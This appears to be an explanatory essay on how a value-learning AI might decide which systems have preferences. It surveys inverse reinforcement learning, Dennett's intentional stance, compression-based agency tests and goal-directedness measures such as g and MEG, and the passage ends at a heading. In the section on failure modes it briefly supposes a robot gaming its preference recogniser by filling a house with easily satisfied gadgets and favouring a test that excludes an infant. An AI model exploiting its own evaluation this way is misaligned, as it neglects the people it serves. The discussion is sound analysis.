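# How a value learner should decide which systems have preferences

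## Why a value learner has to find out who has preferences

A value learner is a system that infers someone's preferences from evidence and then acts to satisfy them. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea because people who write a machine's goals by hand leave out things they care about, and a capable machine pursuing an incomplete list of goals can produce results far from what anyone wanted. Learning the preferences avoids the need for a list. Unlike a machine with hand-written goals, however, a value learner needs a way to tell which things in the world have preferences to learn.

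Suppose a household robot is instructed to satisfy the preferences of everyone in a house that contains an adult, a six-month-old infant, a dog, a thermostat, and a chatbot running on a tablet. The adult can say what she wants. The infant can't, but it cries, and the dog scratches at the door. The thermostat turns the boiler on whenever the room drops below 20 degrees, and its behavior is more consistent than anything the adult does. The chatbot will produce fluent sentences about what it would like if somebody asks. Most people would quickly decide which of these five have preferences, perhaps with some hesitation over the chatbot, but the robot needs a rule for deciding, and its instructions don't provide one.

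### What the standard methods take for granted

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defined value learners as agents that can learn and maximise a utility function they don't know at the start. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. In Dewey's design, which LessWrong's *value learning* page summarises, the agent holds a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. The design works only if somebody gives the agent "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". For the robot, most of the difficulty is in deciding whether things like the infant's crying or the thermostat's click are evidence about what it should maximise.

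Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-developed technique for inferring preferences from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and produces a policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for everything a system may observe. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". One common version, set out in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), describes each situation by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For the dog, the features might be time near the food bowl and time near the door. The algorithm then looks for weights for which a dog maximising the weighted sum would have, on average,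 the same total for each feature as the real dog.

It helps to learn the reward function and not just copy the behaviour, because the reward function is often a much shorter description and also applies in situations the demonstrator never encountered. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the success of this approach in self-driving cars, where engineers infer rewards from expert demonstrations and use them to steer in surroundings the demonstrations did not cover.

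But all of this takes the agent as given. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as inferring "the reward function of an agent". The feature-matching version assumes that the trajectories come from an "expert policy". Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a more ambitious architecture in which the machine builds a broad model of the world, but even there the designers "specially demarcate" one part of the model as the operator before the machine extracts any preferences from it. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, complain that inverse reinforcement learning, though it can infer a person's intentions, doesn't help decide whether something is an agent in the first place.

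If the robot runs such an algorithm on the thermostat's log anyway, it will get a reward function back. The closest possible output to "this system has no preferences" is a reward of zero everywhere. But zero reward makes every action equally good, so it fits the adult exactly as well as it fits the thermostat. Ng and Russell knew about this degeneracy and proposed heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. These heuristics are sensible if an agent is known to be present, but if that is the question, they rule out the only output that could have meant there was no agent.

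### Which systems, and where in them

niplav (2023), in an essay on preference utilitarianism (the view that one ought to satisfy preferences), separates two questions that are easy to run together. The identification problem asks what kinds of physical structure have preferences at all. The location problem asks where in such a structure the preferences are.

Nobody doubts that the adult has preferences, but the robot still has to work out where they lie. She says she wants to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette, so her wants could lie in what she says, in her habits, or in some process in her brain that neither one accurately reflects. With the chatbot, the robot also has to work out whether there are any preferences. If there are, they could belong to the trained network, to the character it plays in one conversation, or to the company that trained it.

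The two problems also interfere with each other, because we have to decide what a thing is before we can test whether it is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. For some activities it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person, and for others it doesn't. Likewise, one could test the thermostat's switch, the switch with the boiler, or the whole heated room. Abel and colleagues use "reference frame" to mean the boundary, variables and standards that an observer fixes before judging agency. The same matter can count as an agent in one frame and not in another.

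Whose preferences a value learner should count is a separate, moral question. Soares raises it for any system built to serve more than its operators: "Are children counted? Are animals?" A robot might be certain that a dog has preferences and still need rules for whom to include.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Although agents pursue goals, a value learner cannot identify them at all by looking for systems whose behaviour maximises a utility function. A system with two actions is enough to show this.

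Each minute the thermostat can do one of two things, heat or idle. Say it heats. Now write down a utility function that gives 1 for heating and 0 for idling. The thermostat has done the best it possibly could. If it had idled, a function with the numbers swapped would have fitted just as well. The trick extends to behaviour that depends on circumstances. Let π be any policy that picks one definite action, π(h), after each history h of what the system has seen and done so far, and define

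u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Over T steps, the policy π collects a total of T, which is the maximum possible, so π is optimal for u whatever policy it is. A system that acts at random is also optimal for a function that assigns every outcome the same number, because all its choices are then equally good.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had already made the general point, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Shah concludes that maximising some utility function doesn't make a thing goal-directed. The argument is valid, and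 the proof above establishes the first premise.

This problem can lead a value learner to withhold help. Suppose the infant is hungry and cries. A function that awards 1 for crying fits its behaviour perfectly, so the robot concludes that the infant is getting exactly what it wants and doesn't feed it. niplav makes this point about people in general: if every choice reveals a preference and nobody ever errs, then everybody's preferences are perfectly satisfied at every moment. The same reasoning implies that a stone lying on the floor has perfectly satisfied preferences too.

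Banning silly utility functions, for instance by allowing only those that score outcomes like room temperature and ignore the actions themselves, helps but isn't enough. It helps because plenty of behaviour is a poor way of reaching any simple outcome. But Abel and colleagues consider a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees, and one can naturally describe it as having the goal of a room at 20 degrees. They conclude that any principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones is a further commitment by the observer, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. The first claim seems right, but "arbitrary" seems too strong, because some of these principles lead to better predictions than others, and the observer doesn't decide how well a prediction does.

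Researchers have turned two kinds of extra principle into formal tests. Compression tests check whether a goal describes the behaviour better than a mechanism does, often by comparing description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. Causal tests check whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. They rely on interventions, which are changes someone makes to a system or its surroundings from outside, rather than changes someone only observes.

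### Dennett's stances

Much of this work descends from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the thing's physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the physical makeup and assumes the thing will behave as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

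Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. He saw a problem with this himself, since the lectern in his lecture hall behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He answered that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help predict anything, because everyone already knew it would stay put and the beliefs and desires were chosen afterwards to fit. The utility function that rewards the thermostat for whatever it does has the same defect. With people and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that nobody could practically get another way.

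Dennett credits Robert Nozick with an objection to that answer, which is that "practically" depends on the observer. Martians with unlimited powers of calculation could predict a stockbroker's every movement from particle physics, without mentioning desires, much as an engineer can explain a thermostat. Whether the broker has desires would then depend on who is looking. Dennett replied that when the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other finger movements or vocal-cord vibrations would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian who predicts the actual movements but doesn't see that the others were interchangeable with them has missed a fact about the world. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

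In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made this more exact with a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white bars, with some dots flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer, unless so many dots are flipped that listing them cancels the saving. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody ever finds it.

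His best case is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a computer built from these cells could play chess. Anyone who spots the chess player can predict what this world will do by looking for White's best move, instead of tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The physics of this world is completely known, so the saving can't be an artefact of not knowing it.

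The intentional stance describes something real, but a value learner needs a more demanding test. Dennett was willing to apply the stance to clams, to apple trees, which he described as cautious about concluding that it is spring, and even, a little, to lightning. He thought that separating the true believers from the systems that are merely convenient to describe this way would be a Sisyphean labour. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett argued for a stricter rule, under which we can legitimately attribute thoughts and wants only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. For example, when an adult phones a plumber, puts down towels and moves the rug, the three actions are connected only by what the adult thinks and wants to do about a leak. A thermostat's behaviour lacks this variety, so Bennett's rule excludes it.

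Dennett himself treats the thermostat's connection to temperature as a matter of degree. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were wired to other equipment, so very little about it is specific to temperature. As it gains the ability to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, there are fewer other things its inner states could be about.

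Dennett also conceded that two observers may interpret the same woman, Ella, through different schemes of belief and desire, both predict her well over the years, and yet disagree on whether she will kill herself. He held that there may be no deeper fact about which scheme gives her real beliefs. This is a harder problem for a robot than for a philosopher, because the robot has to act on one scheme or the other.

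### Two ways of getting it wrong

Over-attribution is calling something an agent when it is not one. A robot that makes this mistake about the thermostat may treat 20 degrees as a resident's wish and weigh it against the wishes of the adult, who is too hot. Under-attribution is failing to recognise an agent. The robot is likely to make this mistake about the infant, whose movements are clumsy and achieve very little by themselves. It could make either mistake about the chatbot, and no one can yet say with much confidence whether the chatbot is an agent.

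A criterion has to work on systems unlike those its designers had in mind. The household robot can't rely on faces or speech, because the dog can't speak and the chatbot has no face. The criterion must also keep working when the robot's understanding of the world changes. Soares points out that a machine may begin by modelling its operator as a simple reward function and end up modelling a shifting mass of cells and atoms, in which it still has to find the operator.

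A usable test also has to tolerate irrationality, because no actual agent is perfectly rational and infants are far from it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports that an observer can identify a person's reward function by assuming the person is fully rational and setting them a well-chosen series of tasks, but that this is impossible with no assumptions about rationality. Yet each allowance for error makes it easier to attribute preferences to systems that have none. With enough allowance, a stone counts as an agent that wants to fly but always fails. The test therefore has to penalize each allowance somehow, much as Dennett's description of the dots gets longer with each exception it lists.

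Finally, the criterion has to work even when something is trying to exploit it, including the value learner itself. Soares discusses an early proposal to train a recogniser of human happiness on faces, voices and posture, and then build a machine that produces as much recognised happiness as it can. That machine would do best by manufacturing cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. A recogniser of preferences can be exploited in the same way. If the robot scores well by satisfying whatever passes its test, it has a reason to fill the house with gadgets that pass and are easy to satisfy, and to prefer a test that the infant fails.

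## Testing whether a goal or a mechanism describes behaviour better

Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a goal does. They give its parabolic path directly, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" leaves open why the stone follows a parabola and not some other path down. A goal works better for AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its policy network, which picks a move from the position on the board, plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description of the network, which would consist mostly of a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

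Orseau and colleagues built a compression test on this contrast, which compares a goal with an input-output rule. (They put the thermostat on the border, because its rule and its goal are about equally short.)

Every behaviour maximises some utility function, so the test counts a goal as a better description than a mechanism only if the goal is both short and informative. A function that rewards the thermostat for whatever it does has to list everything the thermostat does, so it is no shorter than a record of the behaviour. A function that gives zero everywhere is very short but predicts nothing.

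### How the test works

The observer watches a system that receives an input x and returns an output y at every step. The observer then works out how probable the outputs were under each kind of description.

A device, in this scheme, is any rule d that gives probabilities for the next output from the history so far. The observer doesn't know which rule the system follows, so the method averages over all the rules allowed, giving each a prior weight w_d:

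M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x).

For agents, the observer takes a utility function u and an environment and computes which actions lead to the highest expected total utility. The agent picks one of these best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The error rate ε is unknown too, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1, which gives a policy π_u for each goal. Averaging over goals gives

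M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x).

Orseau and colleagues call these two averages mixtures. They give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each, and Bayes' rule then yields

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this in a gridworld, a small maze of squares in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among four balloons coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Each balloon is a possible goal. A device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move, so it can face 24 situations, which allow about 280 trillion deterministic rules.

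Suppose, for example, that the triangle is already moving right, takes ten more steps right along an empty corridor and reaches the red balloon. Suppose also that right was the only best move at every step. Averaged over error rates, an agent that wants the red balloon has a 1/11 probability of making all ten moves correctly. The red goal has a weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture assigns the path a probability of at least 1/44.

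The device mixture has to learn the rule as it goes. If the triangle has made the same move all n times it was in a situation, the mixture gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. For the nine moves the triangle makes when facing an empty square, these probabilities multiply to 1/220. On the tenth move it faces the balloon, which is a new situation, so that move gets 1/4. The probability of all ten moves is therefore 1/880, and the odds are at least 20 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

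### Why a likelihood is a code length

That calculation is also a comparison of description lengths. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a probability for every possible message and want a code that is short on average. The receiver must be able to tell where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Choosing a codeword of L bits rules out every longer string that starts with it, a fraction 2^−L of all strings. These fractions can add up to at most 1, and so can the probabilities. The code is shortest on average when each message's fraction equals its probability p, which makes its codeword log₂(1/p) bits long, give or take rounding.

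So the ten-step path takes about 5.5 bits to describe with the agent mixture and about 9.8 with the device mixture. Listing the ten moves one by one, with four possible directions each, takes 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the 4.3-bit gap corresponds to the odds of 20 to 1.

These lengths already include the bits needed to state the goal. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes the minimum description length principle as choosing the explanation that minimises the bits needed for the model plus the bits needed for the data given the model. In a mixture, the prior weight accounts for the model's bits, so a goal with a weight of 1/4 takes two bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives the general bound that coding with a mixture never takes more bits than coding with its best member plus the logarithm of one over that member's weight.

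### The gridworld trials

Orseau and colleagues report negative log-likelihoods in natural logarithms. Lower is better, and dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
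| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, narrowly |

For the straight path the difference is 6.85, which makes the odds about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. For the circles, the agent description is worse than having no theory, because the agent mixture takes 37.48 on this scale and listing the 25 moves one by one takes 34.7.

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favour of "agent" are close to 100,000 to 1, far higher than for the straight path. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The odds reflect how much evidence has accumulated that the system is pursuing some goal, and a clumsy agent on a long journey can supply more of that evidence than a perfect one on a short journey. A value learner therefore shouldn't treat the odds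 as a measure of how much the system wants something.

The result for the random path is more troubling. A plain list of the 100 moves has a description length of 138.6, which is shorter than either mixture achieves. But the method allows only two answers, and the device mixture does slightly better than the other, so "device" gets a probability of 92%. The same label therefore covers systems that follow a simple rule and systems that neither kind of description explains. If the household robot watched an infant's uncoordinated arm movements, it might well conclude "device" without having found any mechanism.

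These trials do little more than check the formulas. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so there was no independent fact about whether an agent had produced them, and most of the paths were clear cases. Orseau and colleagues leave it to later work to compare the formulas' results with human judgements.

### An agent that changes its mind

In the most instructive trial, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Describing this path as a device's behaviour takes 64.5 nats. Describing it as the behaviour of an agent with one fixed goal takes 92.1, because either balloon as the goal leaves half of the path unexplained. With equal priors, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of the device. If the agent may switch goals, the description takes only 30.3 nats, and the odds become roughly 700 trillion to one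 in favour of the agent.

The two calculations use the same moves, maze and device rules, and differ only in whether the observer allows the agent to change its goal. An observer who assumes fixed goals will therefore classify an agent that changes its goal as a device, with very high confidence. This is a serious failure to recognise preferences, because most of the creatures a value learner should care about change their goals. For example, an adult heading for the kitchen may turn round when the phone rings, and a dog may leave its bowl to go to the door.

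Orseau and colleagues took the idea that people switch goals midway from the psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, and the mathematics from work on data compression. At step t, the observer assigns a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a change of goal. If no change occurs, this adds at most log(t + 1) to the observer's log loss over the whole path. A change adds about log(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of goals. With four balloons as the possible goals, a switch at step 30 adds about 4.8. Predicting a move with certainty, where a blind guess would have had one chance in four, reduces the loss by about 1.4. A new goal therefore has to explain at least four moves before switching to it lowers the total loss.

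Without the penalty for switching goals, the observer could give the triangle a new goal at every step and make any path look purposeful, including the random one.

Recognising that something is an agent doesn't reveal what it wants at a given moment. As the triangle moved towards the green balloon, the probabilities stayed spread across the different goals until the triangle entered the middle corridor, when they settled on green. A robot could be sure for quite some time that it was watching an agent without having a good idea how to help.

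### When there is nothing to compress

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) raises two objections to the test. One is that a system with very few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. If a mouse can only go left or right, every policy already has a very short description, and a goal can't shorten it.

Suppose the mouse faces the same choice n times. Its possible goals are cheese on the left and cheese on the right, and a device has only this one situation to react to. If the mouse goes right every time, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give this a probability of 1/(n + 1) under both the device mixture and the agent mixture. The two mixtures also agree on any other sequence of lefts and rights, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 1 however long the observer watches.

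Because the method averages over all error rates up to 100%, a mouse that wants the right-hand cheese and never errs is exactly as probable as a mouse that wants the left-hand cheese and always errs. A value learner would therefore have no grounds for choosing between a preference and its opposite. It could exclude error rates above one half, but that is an assumption about rationality that doesn't come from the observed behaviour.

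Kenton and colleagues also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it passes systems that succeed by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more broadly that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, since behaviour then becomes the marker of agency and can mislead about the process behind it. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo ask whether a system's internal states change in a way consistent with beliefs and goals, rather than comparing how well different descriptions predict its behaviour. This excludes some accidental successes, but it requires access to the internal states, which the robot has for the thermostat but not for the dog.

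### Which devices and which goals

The result also depends on which goals and devices the observer includes in the two mixtures. The triangle on the wall-following path could be described as wanting to stay near walls, but the four balloons were the only goals included. The devices could react to a wall ahead and to the last move, which is all that wall-following needs. A wider set of goals might have narrowed the gap, and devices that couldn't detect walls would have fit the path less well. This is an example of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe.

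McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that agents and non-agents can be separated in this way even in principle. They object that Orseau and colleagues start from already well-defined classes of agents and devices. They also prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some goal in some environment. In the environment they construct for a given policy, success occurs with probability 3/4 at each step until the system first deviates from the policy, and never after that. This result is stronger than the proof that every behaviour maximises something, because no other behaviour does equally well and the goal therefore predicts everything the system does.

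But their environment contains a complete copy of the policy, so describing the environment takes at least about as many bits as describing the policy directly. The theorem rules out a test that treats all goals equally, but not one that penalises goals for their length. It does show that the test's result depends entirely on these penalties, which the observer has to choose.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), argues that students of agency shouldn't ignore simple systems such as thermostats, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important. A theorist loses nothing by treating a thermostat as if it had a goal, so the policy is reasonable for theory, but it is worse for a robot deciding whether to heat a room, because the robot might treat the thermostat's goal as a preference it should satisfy.

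Observers may agree that a system has a goal without knowing exactly what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same run. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. This goes too far if it means that the choice of model is a matter of taste, since replacing the cheese with bread would distinguish some of these goals. But an observer who only watches may never see the cheese replaced.

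The agent mixture also assumes that an agent that errs picks at random among the wrong actions. But an adult who searches three wrong drawers for her keys is acting sensibly on a false belief. The general theory allows for agents that are still learning about their environment, but the agents in the trials knew the maze. Under this assumption, people with systematic misconceptions would look less like agents than they are.

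### The interpreter and the speed prior

The Solomonoff prior removes the need to choose the devices by hand, but it undermines the distinction between devices and agents. It is the standard way to admit every rule that a computer could follow. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and it learns any computable pattern quickly.

The reason is that a planner is also a program. Somewhere among the devices is an interpreter, a program that takes a goal as input, works out the best actions and predicts those. Let its length be c bits. For every goal of ℓ bits, there is then a device of about ℓ + c bits that makes exactly the same predictions as the agent with that goal. It follows that

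M_d ≥ 2^−c · M_g,

so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1. Orseau and colleagues put it in terms of cost: describing an agent as a device never costs more than the interpreter does.

This only limits the odds in favour of an agent, and a planner of 100 bits would still permit odds of 10^30 to 1. But c depends on the programming language. In a language with planning as a built-in command, c is close to zero and no system can get much better than even odds of being an agent. Conversely, any deterministic device can be described as an agent whose utility function rewards exactly what the device does. This adds only a little to the length of the description, and the addition grows only with the logarithm of the time. With such broad priors on both sides, watching for longer does little to separate a goal from a deterministic rule, and much of the result depends on the language.

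Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the Solomonoff prior for devices with the speed prior, which also penalises programs for the time they take to run. An interpreter for Go may be a short program, but if it searches exhaustively for the best move, it will take so long to run that the speed prior gives it a very low probability. This fits the original intuition about AlphaGo, because "it wants to win" was a short description of the network only when the time needed to work out which moves win was ignored.

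The new problem arises because a device's running time now counts against it, while an agent can still plan without penalty. (Orseau and colleagues let the agent use the Bellman equation without penalty. This equation finds the best action by working backwards from the value of later states.) Any device that computes slowly can then get a higher weight when the observer redescribes it as an agent with a contrived utility function, and everything may start to look like an agent. Their remedy is to penalise goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. The weight of a 20-bit goal would drop from about one in a million to about one in a trillion.

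The theory gives no particular reason to choose a factor of two, and the gridworld trials used neither the speed prior nor the doubled penalty. The penalty is also small for simple goals such as "keep the room at 20 degrees" and large for goals that take many bits to state. An adult's preferences presumably take many bits to state, so a value learner using this correction would need more evidence to recognise that an adult has preferences than to recognise that a thermostat does.

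### Later compression tests

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) records the intuition that something isn't an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour. Although this seems to contradict the approach here, the two are compatible if the short formula is a mechanism. AlphaGo looks like an agent because its goal is short and its mechanism is long, while the stone doesn't because its mechanism is short too.

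The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy turned this difference into a score, which Xu and Rivera (2024) describe in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. For each candidate goal, one finds the shortest policy that does at least as well as the system, then subtracts the combined length of the goal and the machine used to describe the environment from the length of that policy. The system's score is the largest difference for any goal. A stone scores close to zero, since doing nothing is a very short policy for reaching the ground. This handles lucky accidents better than a comparison of likelihoods, because it measures how hard the success was to achieve. But the lengths ignore running time, so a short program that searches exhaustively counts as a short policy. The interpreter seems to limit this score too. Finding the best goal also means searching through all utility functions,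 which nobody can do in practice.

Xu and Rivera wanted a measure that was easier to compute. They generate policies in three ways: at random, by finding near-optimal policies for random reward functions, and by finding near-optimal policies for sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions and so take fewer bits to describe. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under a more goal-directed method to its probability under a less goal-directed one. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from the two methods gives a policy probability p of coming from the more goal-directed one, the ratio is p/(1 − p). This applies Bayes' rule as Orseau and colleagues do, but with a trained classifier in place of explicit mixtures.

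In 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, policies that optimised a reward less often got stuck in a state by choosing an action that led straight back to it. This was the most useful clue for telling them from other policies. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. Some versions received a training signal from every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) and others from a single random token per sequence. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell the versions apart, even on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per sequence in between.

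The result is real but doesn't show much about goals. The classifier detected how densely a model had received its training signal, and it is hard to see why a model trained on one token in each sequence would have goals any more than a model trained on all of them. A value learner that used this classifier on the household chatbot would learn something about the chatbot's training. According to *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 invitation to mathematicians, "goal" and "belief" still need definitions precise enough for someone to measure them in an AI system.

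Ruffini compresses something else, namely the effect that a system has on the world. Run the world with a regulator switched on, run it again with the regulator switched off, and compare the length K of the shortest program that reproduces each record:

Δ = K(off) − K(on).

If Δ is positive, the regulator has made the world simpler to describe. Ruffini proves that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information, and concludes that the regulator behaves as if it had a model of the world, an objective and a planner. He stresses that this is a way of representing the regulator and doesn't imply that it really plans. Nobody can compute K exactly, so in practice one would estimate it by running an ordinary file compressor on both records.

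The comparison with the "off" run is essential because a simple record doesn't by itself show that the regulator knows much about the world. Ruffini imagines a world that multiplies its output by whatever the regulator sends. A regulator that sends only zeros would produce a perfectly simple record while knowing almost nothing about that world. The comparison isn't proof either, because a regulator can simplify a world by chance, so Ruffini relies on large gaps between the runs that persist across many tasks.

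For a value learner, the test's main weakness is that it assigns every regulator the same objective of making the record simple. This objective fits a thermostat rather well, but not an adult playing the piano or the crying infant, who both make the sounds in the house harder to compress. One can measure a different record, but choosing the right one requires some idea of what the system is trying to control. The test also requires more of the observer than the gridworld trials did, because somebody has to switch the thermostat off as well as log its behaviour.

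## Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Two measures quantify goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour. Both compare the system with chance. The agents-and-devices test instead compares a goal with a mechanism, and its odds don't show how strongly a system pursues a goal.

### How many policies would do as well

Vanessa Kosoy, whose length-based score came up in the last section, also proposed a measure called g as part of a protocol by which an AI would find its user. Take a system and a candidate utility function U. Keep the rest of the world as it is, but replace the system's policy with one drawn at random. Then

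g = −log₂ Pr[ U(random policy) ≥ U(own policy) ].

Suppose a dog reaches the food bowl in a maze with ten forks, where only one of the 1,024 possible routes ends at the bowl. A policy that turns left or right at random does as well with probability 1/1,024, so g is 10 bits.

Every system scores highly on some contrived goal, so Kosoy subtracts the goal's description length, K(U), from g. If "be at the food bowl" takes 4 bits to state, the dog has 6 bits in favour of agency. A goal that lists the ten turns one by one might take 12 bits, which gives a score of minus 2. Kosoy also ranks goals by giving each a probability proportional to 2^(g − K(U)). The bowl is therefore 256 times as probable as the list of turns, although both goals fit the dog's behaviour perfectly.

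The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described an earlier form of this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He rated a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. He noticed that the rating depends on what one takes for granted. A solution that a snail would almost never find can look obvious, and therefore not improbable, to a person. Turning at random seems a natural baseline in the maze, but it is much less clear what a random policy would be for an adult with a telephone and a bank account.

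Because g measures rarity, it is low for any goal that is easy to achieve. If half of the 1,024 routes led to food, g would be 1 bit, however hungry the dog was. The adult in the robot's house strongly wants to keep breathing, but almost any policy open to her achieves that, so g is close to zero. A value learner that used g to measure the strength of a preference would conclude that she cares more about her crossword than about breathing.

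The value of g is also hard to compute. Estimating it by trial takes roughly 2^g random policies, about a thousand for the dog and a trillion for a system with a g of 40, and the observer has to know what would have happened under each one.

### Predicting choices from a goal and a level of skill

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to Dennett. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is higher the more a goal helps an observer predict what the system does. To work out what a goal predicts, MacDermott and colleagues consider every attainable level of success, because an agent can have a goal without pursuing it flawlessly. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible, as measured by entropy. Predicting behavior with such a policy requires no assumptions about the system except its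 goal and how well it achieves it.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse can see which, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The maximum entropy policies then go towards the cheese with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β, the rationality parameter, stands for skill. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and as β grows the mouse approaches perfection. The best predictor is the one that does exactly as well as the real mouse, with p = 0.8. That requires e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log-probability it gives to the mouse's moves is

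0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

whereas a coin flip gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit.

With more than one decision, the gains add up:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π(D) − log 1/n_D ) ].

Here π(D) is the probability the predicting policy assigns to the decision D in the situation where the system makes it, and n_D is the number of options. The average is over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over the maximum entropy policies for the goal.

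MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. First, multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, doesn't change it. This matters because utilities have no natural unit. With a cruder method that fixes β at 1, the perfect mouse's average log-probability rises from −0.13 to −0.018 just because the cheese is worth 2 instead of 1. Second, the score ranges from zero, for a uniformly random system, to the sum of log n_D over all decisions, for a system whose policy is the only best one or the only worst one. Third, a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If nothing the dog does changes tomorrow's weather, all its policies do equally well by the weather, and the most random of them predicts the dog's behaviour no better than chance.

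Comparisons between systems can be misleading because the upper limit on the score depends on the number of options. A chatbot that picks each token from 50,000 could score up to 10.8 nats per token, while a thermostat choosing between heating and idling can score at most 0.69 nats per decision.

In the agents-and-devices test, the odds that a mouse with two options was an agent stayed even however long it was observed, because a simple rule explained its behavior as well as a goal did. MEG gives the same mouse the maximum score, because it compares the goal only with chance. If the room is too cold half the time and the thermostat heats exactly then, the thermostat also gets the maximum, 0.69 nats per decision, for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. A value learner that used MEG alone would therefore have no grounds for ranking the mouse above the thermostat.

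### The grid with a cliff

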